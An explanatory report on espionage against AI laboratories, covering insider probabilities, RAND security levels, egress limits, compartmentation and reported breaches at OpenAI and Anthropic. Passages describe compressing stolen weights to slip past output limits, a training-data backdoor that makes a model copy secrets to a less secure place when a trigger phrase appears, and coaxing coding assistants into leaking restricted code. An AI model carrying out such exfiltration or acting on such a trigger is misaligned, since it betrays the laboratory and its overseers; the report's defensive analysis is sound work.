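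OpenAI tells its employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has reached the cleaning or kitchen staff. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings about espionage.

In a November 2026 indictment, prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a Russian, of photographing employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near a technology company's office in Palo Alto. The company is probably Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in the war, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff* reports that his notebook contained profiles of employees, listing their relatives and perceived strengths and weaknesses. A recruiter could use such a profile to decide whether to approach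 an employee with friendship, money or threats.

Training is most useful if it leads employees to report an approach early. In 2020 a Russian tried to recruit a Tesla employee to plant ransomware, software that locks a company's data until the company pays. The employee told Tesla and the FBI, which stopped the attack, according to Finansavisen's *Russer tiltalt for å ha planlagt hackangrep i Tesla* (2021). Nobody has shown a link to the Russian government. An employee who has already accepted a watch or done a forbidden favour has more to lose by reporting, so the training needs to come before that.

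### How likely is it that spies are already inside?

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. He said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies, but NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence from him for this. Coxon has seen how the companies hire and says they do little vetting, but a researcher would not normally see the results of counter-espionage investigations. He is also campaigning for mandatory background checks.

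A large company can have a 90% chance of employing at least one spy even if very few of its employees are likely to be spies. Suppose each of a company's *n* employees has the same small probability *p* of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a company of 5,000, the probability of at least one spy reaches 90% when *p* is about 0.00046, or one employee in 2,200.

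| Share of employees compromised | Expected number in a company of 5,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 2,200 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

If Coxon meant a 90% chance that two companies of this size each have at least one spy, about one in 1,700 employees would have to be a spy. Twitter had around 4,000 employees in 2015, and two were alleged recruits, which is a rate of one in 2,000. Coxon's figure is therefore not absurd for a company that a state badly wants to infiltrate. But Twitter is a biased example, since it comes to mind only because someone discovered the spying there.

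The calculation also assumes that states recruit employees independently of one another. This may not hold, because a state that has recruited one employee can use that person to find others. If spies came in groups of five at the same average rate of one in 2,200, the chance of at least one spy would fall from 90% to 37%.

A spy in the company may also lack access to the weights. At a rate of one spy per 2,200 people, a group of 50 with access would have about a 2% chance of including a spy. The real risk is probably higher, since a state would target those 50.

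Officials have said more about how serious the threat is than about how often leaks happen. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counter-intelligence priorities. Some Trump administration officials allege that some Chinese employees of technology companies share secrets with Beijing, but the allegation doesn't specify how many. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, has counted 224 instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, according to CBN's *Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win*. That averages eight or nine a year across the whole country, counting only known instances.

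Security firms have a commercial reason to make the threat sound large. After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told reporters that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That would mean companies catch about one spy in seven, and Watt gave no basis for the estimate. Prosecutors have not accused Alfozan of working for a foreign state.

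Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *AI Security Priorities*. They argue that AI laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle alone, but they don't estimate how many spies are inside. Several of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations. They disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the paper.

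There is better evidence that states have the motive and the opportunity. Amodei said he was sure people were trying to steal Anthropic's secrets and that they might be succeeding. Former OpenAI employees say colleagues warned the company's leaders for years about lax controls, which they thought would let foreign governments obtain sensitive information fairly easily, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. States have therefore very likely tried to recruit employees at the leading laboratories, and it is plausible that at least one has succeeded. But we can't tell from the public evidence whether the probability of success is Coxon's 90% or 50%. A 50% probability would require one compromised employee in about 7,200.

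The most convincing evidence would come from the recruiting state, such as a defector's testimony or intercepted messages like those that exposed Fuchs. A laboratory could also plant distinctive false details in its confidential files and watch for them abroad. If a Chinese developer suddenly used an unpublished technique, that would be weaker evidence, because its researchers might have invented it themselves or learned it from a new colleague. Laboratories could help by publishing how many recruitment approaches and fraudulent job applications they detect each year, along with the size of their staff.

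The more thorough an investigation is, the more finding nothing would lower the estimated chance of infiltration. Suppose that chance starts at 90% and investigators would expose any infiltration half the time. If they found none, the chance would fall only to 82%. If they would expose it nine times out of ten, finding none would lower the chance to 47%.

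## Which controls stop one employee from copying the weights?

A laboratory can limit how much any one employee could copy, even if it can't tell whether a foreign state has recruited one of them. This works better for model weights than for most secrets, because weights are far too large to memorise and most staff need only the model's answers. In a 2024 report, RAND recommends a whole set of controls, because a strong defence against one kind of theft doesn't make up for a weak defence against another.

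### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

A thief inside the company will look for the least guarded copy. Researchers copy models for routine work, such as running an experiment on a different server, and every extra copy needs its own access rules and monitoring. In May 2025 researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, according to Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group in which security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists plan how to reach SL5.

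At SL2, a laboratory keeps weights only on servers and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. The whole development team may still have access. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places, for example one each for training, research and customer service, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Employees can't make another copy themselves. If the laboratory needs one for a new data centre, several people have to approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

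RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it, since no employee has a reason to. Many experts think such decoys don't work. Central storage leaves the administrators of the remaining systems with a lot of power, so the laboratory has to limit their number too.

At SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

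A calculation shows how much reducing the number of people with access can help. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 is compromised, independently of everyone else. The formula used earlier for Jacob Coxon's estimate gives the chance that at least one person with access is compromised, and a similar formula gives the chance that at least two are.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
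|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

### A second person's approval

If every copy needs two-person authorisation, a lone insider among the 20 can't copy the weights. The last column of the table is then the relevant one, and the chance that the group contains two compromised people is about one in 5,000.

That figure assumes that each person's chance of being compromised is independent of the others', which is as doubtful here as in the calculation for Coxon's estimate. If a state learns who the 20 are and concentrates on them, each might have a one in 50 chance of being compromised instead of one in 1,000. The chance of at least one being compromised would then be 33%, and of at least two, 6%. Even at one in 1,000, if the first insider had a one in ten chance of bringing in a second, by recruiting a colleague or recommending an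 accomplice for a job, the chance of at least two would rise from 0.02% to about 0.2%.

A loyal second person may also help a leaker. Linwei Ding's intern at Google scanned Ding's badge for him as a favour. A busy engineer may approve a trusted colleague's request without reading it, or leave a computer unlocked. In a laboratory with honest staff and a relaxed culture, help of this kind is probably a bigger risk than a conspiracy.

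Some of these weaknesses have remedies. The US government security standard that the SL5 Task Force builds on suggests rotating the people who give approvals, which makes it harder for two of them to collude. A laboratory can also split the key that decrypts the weights, so that neither person holds all of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of technical enforcement in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's first draft standard. They also want at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

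The rule must also cover the software that guards the weights, since an engineer who could change that software without a second person's approval could switch off the approval step. At SL3, at least two people must approve every update to sensitive code. RAND warns that systems often have ways around this, such as an emergency command that forces a change through or a route to the files that bypasses the usual tools.

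### Letting staff use weights without reading them

Most people who work with a model never need to see its weights. A hardened interface is a small program that lets them use the model through only a few functions, without direct access to the weights. In the simplest version, the user sends and receives text, and the weights stay on the server. For researchers who train the model further, RAND proposes two more functions, one that runs data through the model and returns the result, and one that passes error signals back through it.

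The security team has to consider what someone could learn by using each function many times. For example, an employee could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight, even though that function would look harmless.

Some researchers need to run their own code on the weights, which a short list of functions doesn't allow. RAND describes two options for them. They can send code to a server that returns only a small amount of output, or they can work in a closed room where they may do anything with the weights but can't bring in or take out electronic devices. The room's security depends on how little a person can carry out in memory or on paper. But the room is expensive, hard to provide for a large staff, and vulnerable to storage devices small enough to hide.

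In 2024, much of the software researchers already used, including popular interpretability tools, gave full access to the weights and so fit none of these options. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so the change would affect some safety researchers more than most of their colleagues.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in a draft that proposes keeping the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only code the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody could write and run code interactively there, so an interpretability researcher who now revises an experiment within minutes of seeing a result would have to wait for each change to be tested and signed. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could still run outside the enclave under looser rules.

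### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit works even if nobody knows how a thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains.

For example, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2.1 terabytes. Copying them out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 28 minutes. If the laboratory limited outbound traffic to one megabyte a second, it would take 24 days.

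A transfer time of 24 days isn't long enough to ensure that someone stops the insider. Ding uploaded Google's documents for almost a year without anyone stopping him. In that time, an insider with a connection of one megabyte a second could have copied the example model fourteen times. For systems on which researchers run their own code, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than one percent of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that limit is 21 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 670 bytes a second.

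RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 175 years to take the model. But 50 researchers at full quota would take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 29% of the weights, so a laboratory with a model of this size would have to reduce the quotas or the number of accounts to stay within the one percent cap.

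Customers need far more data than researchers do. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues use an estimate of 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That adds up to three terabytes a day, more than the whole model in the example. Video raises the total further, because half an hour of it contains tens of thousands of times as much data as the ten pages.

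This difference helps explain a heated argument among RAND's experts. Some called egress limits incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate users, while others said the limits wouldn't work and would severely harm those users. The supporters are more convincing about research systems, whose output can be tiny. The sceptics have a point about systems that serve the public, where a thief could hide pieces of the weights among ordinary answers.

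Researchers have proposed several ways to tighten the limit without cutting customers off. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a laboratory could compress answers before sending them and set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the most capable model could give very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply to the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data. The aim is to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a laboratory move from SL3 to SL4.

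Anyone with administrator rights can change a limit set in software, so at SL4 RAND calls for limits built into hardware. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a hardware limit, as the last barrier if monitoring fails. They acknowledge that it works only while models are much larger than the output people legitimately need. It does little to protect source code and know-how, which are small enough to fit under almost any usable limit.

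### How compression weakens the limit

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system, but a thief may not need all of a model's data. RAND noted in 2024 that a model can still work well with each weight rounded from sixteen bits to four, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. It therefore advised laboratories to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than their stored size.

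Brown and colleagues found that the tenfold allowance may be too small. Developers usually compress a model so that it still runs quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, which allows much stronger compression. The researchers tested this on a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After what they describe as sixteenfold compression and some retraining, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. (They report 1.15 bits per parameter, which is nearer fourteenfold if the original used 16 bits.)

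Their higher figures, of up to 100-fold and beyond, have less support. The researchers based them on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in larger models, without fully testing what those models could still do. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, with much less retraining, the strongest compression, to about 1.5 bits per parameter, cut the score from 70.5% to 48.5%. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model would keep its most valuable abilities after such compression.

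A laboratory should still allow for the possibility when it sets a limit. The following table shows the 2.1-terabyte model at different levels of compression. The last column uses Brown and colleagues' assumption that defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so a theft that takes *T* days has a 0.999 to the power *T* chance of succeeding.

| Compression | Time at one megabyte a second | Time at one percent of the weights a year | Chance of escaping notice at the yearly limit |
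|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 days | 100 years | practically zero |
| Tenfold | 2.4 days | 10 years | 3% |
| Sixteenfold | 1.5 days | 6 years | 10% |
| Hundredfold | 6 hours | 1 year | 69% |

The daily chance of detection is a guess, and a laboratory that watched its traffic closely could raise it. The table shows that a loose limit gives almost no protection against a thief who compresses the weights, while a strict one still delays the theft by a year or more. By then a newer model may well have overtaken the stolen one.

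Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves. One was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. Another was to change the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but an attacker could largely undo these changes.

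They favour the third defence, a watermark in the weights that records when and where the laboratory made a particular copy. The watermark takes a fraction of a second to add and survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose. It could help investigators trace a leaked model to a data centre and narrow the list of suspects. It can't prevent a theft, though, and is of little use if a foreign intelligence service never lets outsiders examine its copy.

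### Protecting weights in memory and in the building

A computer has to decrypt the weights to work with them, so someone who administers the machine can read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the memory encrypted or otherwise out of the administrator's reach, though the administrator can still switch the machine off. Before the chip receives the weights, it sends a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and the software running on it. The system that holds the decryption key checks this statement and releases the key only if the chip and software are both on its approved list.

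RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI models. Thiergart and colleagues reported that gaps remained in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, some of the protection depends on a separate processor instead of the AI chip itself. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. Redesigning a chip takes years, so laboratories have to tell manufacturers what they need long before they buy.

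Confidential computing also can't detect whether approved software is malicious, so if an insider gets a harmful program onto the approved list, the chip will run it. Several operations that look harmless individually may also leak the weights when combined. The protection therefore still depends on careful code review and on the second person's approval.

Network controls don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a drive that holds 2.1 terabytes fits in a pocket. At SL3, anyone coming from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the machines. Guards search the premises for intruders often, perhaps hourly, and for unauthorised devices perhaps monthly. These measures work better against strangers than against a technician who has a reason to be there.

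At SL4, the laboratory bans devices near the machines and logs all access in detail. At SL5, someone supervises every person who enters, whatever their rank. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected information, and an escort for everyone else. Interlocking doors would let people through one at a time, and no equipment inside could use a wireless connection.

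Their design creates a new risk, because any transfer too large for the egress limit would have to leave the enclave on an encrypted drive. The laboratory would therefore sometimes have someone carry its whole model out of the building. A stolen drive would be useless without the key, so controlling access to the keys is as important as controlling physical access.

### What each security level adds against insiders

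SL3 relies largely on software and rules to guard against insiders. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of flaws that the defenders don't. SL5 is much more inconvenient because it requires isolation.

| Control | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations on dedicated machines | Physical separation, with a small number of defined connections | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |
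| Approval | Two people for sensitive code, plus a security review of sensitive actions | An enforced delay for review | No backup way to recover lost keys |
| Output | Hardened interfaces and quotas | Limits built into hardware | Strict limits even for people with approved access |
| Hardware | Machines from reviewed suppliers | Confidential computing, where available | Formal verification of key components |
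| Data centre | Locked doors or checkpoints, and regular searches | More guards and a ban on nearby devices | Supervision of everyone, and routine device inspections |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The last row refers to defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack every layer separately, and if they breach one, the laboratory must treat the whole system as having failed. At SL3, the testers also receive an employee's login details to find out what an insider could do.

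Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. That estimate is now well over a year old. If it was right, most leading laboratories hadn't fully reached SL3, the first level designed to stop one dishonest employee.

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard therefore starts with what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

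Enclaves have some large drawbacks. Each one has to fit in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly over a network. A developer that spreads a training run across several data centres might have to carry updates between them on drives, perhaps once a day, or else keep each run at one site. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and invite better solutions.

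### Can any laboratory withstand a state's top-priority effort?

RAND's experts ranged from those who considered SL3 enough to those who thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation. RAND took the middle position that laboratories couldn't reach SL5 in 2024 but could get there with new hardware and probably with help from national security agencies.

The pessimists can point to a long record of breaches. Attackers have stolen secrets from American intelligence agencies, which had far more experience of espionage than any AI company has. Isolating systems from the internet has failed too. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, a mechanic allegedly carried the sabotage software into the plant on a USB device. Several government specialists told RAND that most of the top-priority attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record probably understates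 how often defences fail.

A laboratory has an advantage those victims lacked, because anyone stealing model weights has to get a very large amount of data out. A spy can do great harm with a few documents, and Stuxnet only had to get a small program into the plant. A limit on outgoing data applies whether or not anyone has recognised the thief. This is the best argument for optimism, and it still holds, though less strongly, when the weights can be compressed.

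But SL3 isn't enough against a state, despite the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe this attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion, several years and techniques the public doesn't know about. Such an operation could recruit two insiders instead of one, or tamper with the device that enforces the egress limit before the laboratory installs it. At SL3 the limit can be software, and the attacker has to defeat only two independent layers.

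Staff remain the hardest part to secure. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help. But Thiergart argued in her talk that the government's methods suit AI companies badly, because security clearances take too long, strict compartmentation would slow research too much, and few leading engineers would move somewhere remote to live near a data centre.

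Public evidence suggests that no laboratory can withstand a state's top-priority operation today, and nobody has shown that one will be able to by 2029. Even a finished SL5 might not stop every such operation. SL5 may still be worth pursuing because states run far more standard operations than top-priority ones, so a laboratory that only top-priority operations could breach would be vulnerable to far fewer attacks.

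The network in the draft standard has no outside connections, which suits a model that a company uses for its own research but not one that it sells online. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep running models for customers at SL5.

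## Why are code and know-how harder to protect than weights?

A frontier model's weights are one enormous file that few people need to read, so a laboratory can tightly restrict access to them. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to its unreleased weights and restricts the data that can leave the systems holding them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Source code and algorithmic insights are harder to protect this way because they take up little space and exist in many places at once, and researchers can't work without them.

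RAND proposes capping outgoing data at one percent of the weights' size per year. Under that cap, stealing a 2.1-terabyte model would take a century, but sending out ten pages of plain text explaining how to train it would take 45 seconds. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would need about 17 hours, if they contained only text.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how easily an insight leaks depends on its complexity, how many staff need it, where it exists and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so securing the code doesn't protect the other two. Even the most valuable insights can be hard to guard. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as compact as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

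Some insights get out even if no one leaks them. Once a company sells a model that reasons through a problem before answering, every competitor knows that such a model is possible. The company can still protect how it trained the model.

### RAND's 44 methods of attack

RAND's earlier study of weights listed 38 attack methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep all 38 and add six, for a total of 44 in nine categories.

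| Category | Methods | An example for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting outdated software on a researcher's laptop |
| Misusing existing credentials | 3 | Finding a password that someone left in shared code |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Forging a login |
| Going around the access controls | 2 | Opening a forgotten copy of a research notebook |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
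| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing a researcher out in conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Planting a microphone in a meeting room |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Posing as a research partner or consultant |

Five of the six additions involve someone seeing, hearing or remembering an insight, and none of them would get terabytes of weights out of a building: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over a shoulder, elicitation in conversation, and leaks by former employees.

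In the sixth, which is more exotic, an attacker would tamper with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place when a certain phrase or date appears in its input. Anthropic has shown that a model can keep this kind of hidden trigger through ordinary safety training, but the trigger in its experiment made the model write insecure code rather than steal anything.

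The experts considered several methods feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and getting information from former employees. Such methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about human intelligence.

These ratings come from twenty people. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten answered separately. All twenty rated each method as either feasible or not. Most were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the attacks than how much the defences would slow researchers down.

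### Conversations, screens and AI assistants

Elicitation means steering an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person gives away information. AI researchers are good targets because their field grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. They may also not know which details their employer regards as secret. Warning them to be careful doesn't help much with that, so the laboratory has to tell them which techniques are sensitive. But a list of the most sensitive techniques would itself be worth stealing, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving sensitive projects meaningless code names and keeping the key secret.

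Screens are another weak point. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers read sensitive information off screens and desks in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI laboratories, and the sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens. Even so, a single visible page of a training recipe could reveal useful know-how.

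A hidden audio recorder could capture a business plan or a research idea, but not model weights. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who has been arrested, of hiding one in toilet paper in an executive conference room. A surveillance image in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) shows a man, whom the charging document identifies as Alfozan, looking behind the television where the device had been.

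According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who would probably meet Saudi ministers. Reuters does not report that the tool showed him anything he had no right to read.

If an AI assistant can search a company's entire codebase, its answers may draw on files that the person asking can't open. Outsiders can exploit assistants too. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. A laboratory therefore has to give an assistant the same access rights as the employee using it.

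### What the five insight security levels require

RAND has a second scale for insights, from insight security level 1 (ISL1) to ISL5, which works in the same way as its scale for weights. A laboratory also has to protect the weights, partly because they reveal some of the techniques behind them. But it may choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

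The central measure is compartmentation, which means giving each person access only to the projects that person's work requires.

| Level | How the laboratory divides its research | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No divisions | Software that detects intruders, test models off the public internet, and confidentiality agreements that name insights |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Encrypted devices, approved channels for sensitive messages, security training and exit procedures |
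| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, lists of authorised people and logged transfers | No personal devices or USB drives, limits on copying text and capturing screens, and clear desks |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Soundproof rooms, no Wi-Fi, no outside AI coding assistants, travel rules and searches at the exit |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

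The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which place little burden on laboratories. ISL3 starts to hinder researchers, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. At ISL4 the laboratory controls parts of its employees' lives outside work. It reviews their papers and social media posts, and those with the most sensitive access have to report relationships that a foreign state could exploit.

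A laboratory that adopted ISL5 could lose some of its best people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a rule that would limit certain insights to people cleared by one country and give foreign staff no routine access to them. Many leading AI researchers in America are foreign citizens, so the laboratory would have to rebuild some of its teams.

Experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofing and shielded buildings essential for defending against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Both sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that the strictest measures would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption, and RAND leaves that decision to the laboratories.

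### OpenAI's shared code repository

In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation of OpenAI's security, republished by NDTV. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Software companies like this arrangement because an engineer can change a shared component once for everybody. At OpenAI, it also meant that anyone with access to the code could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

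OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, its most important model. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner then gave some board members a memo about Chinese infiltration. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that every employee could read the GPT-4 details.

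The monorepo's size and complexity may once have put off a thief who didn't know where to look, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can now search that much material. In 2022, an intruder with a stolen login and a few hours of access might have copied a random sample of files and needed an expert to make sense of them. An intruder using an agent could now find the files on a particular training technique in the same few hours.

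AI can also help an intruder get in. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and that they reached the monorepo from there. OpenAI thanked them for reporting the break-in and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains only part of its code, no critical details of its models, and no weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving security infrastructure.

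Both accounts could be true. A laboratory can isolate its newest model and still leave a great deal of useful know-how in its ordinary code, such as the software that keeps a training run going across thousands of chips. Ding's documents were about that kind of infrastructure. OpenAI's statement that the weights are elsewhere is reassuring about the weights, but outsiders can't judge from it how much a rival could learn from the rest.

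Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the two lowest levels in place. The investigation gives some reason to doubt this. RAND describes ISL1 as a level where any employee who can log in can read any team's work, and the monorepo was nearly that open for many projects. Sharing by need, which starts at ISL2, requires no new technology, but a company must give up the open sharing its engineers value.

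Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had trouble securing its chat channels. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. On 3 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

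### Compartmentation and its price

The earlier calculation about access to weights also applies to research secrets. If each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, a laboratory that lets all its 1,000 researchers read everything has a 63% chance of exposing any given secret to a spy. Dividing the secrets among ten compartments of 100 researchers each cuts that to 10%, although the laboratory is still just as likely to employ a spy.

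This benefit shrinks as people need access to more compartments. The chance rises to 18% if each researcher works in two of the ten, and to 39% if each works in five. Researchers often need access to more than one, because an idea about data may depend on an idea about training.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, on another team, chooses the data for future models, so she needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

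Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of what she needs. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary without revealing the technique. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

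At ISL4, two people have to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark that would identify her if the copy leaked, and the software applies the same export restrictions to anything she writes from it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks the summary, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

Chen gets an answer every time, but it takes longer at each level. Whoever writes the summary also has to guess what will be useful to her. Because she never sees the recipe, she can't spot an error in it or think of a new use for it. A laboratory can't measure how many ideas its staff miss this way, though it can measure how long they wait for approvals.

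The American atomic bomb project faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the project's main problems, because he believed this would speed up the work. It probably did, but one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union.

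The best evidence from an AI laboratory concerns OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had put projects into "tents" restricted to people cleared for each project. According to The Decoder, staff developing o1, an early reasoning model, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance.

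The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", and that OpenAI later let more people into the particular projects they needed. Some of these problems therefore came from the initial all-or-nothing access, and finer divisions reduced them.

This evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people, and nobody has published a figure for the time lost. OpenAI still released o1 in 2024, so the tent didn't prevent a major advance, but nobody knows whether the model would have arrived sooner without the tent. The tents covered only some of the company's work, and Hacktron's researchers reached the monorepo a year after the Financial Times report.

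A laboratory probably gains most by compartmentalizing a few recent techniques that rivals don't yet have. ISL2's need-to-know sharing and ISL3's logged transfers seem justified for those techniques. Applying the same rules to code that only repeats published methods would annoy researchers and protect very little.

### What a departing employee can take

When AI researchers leave, they often go to a competitor. RAND's ISL2 requires a formal exit procedure in which the laboratory closes the person's accounts, collects their devices, asks them to confirm that no company data remains in private accounts, and reminds them of any confidentiality agreement. This helps protect files if someone checks the answers. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he still had his copies.

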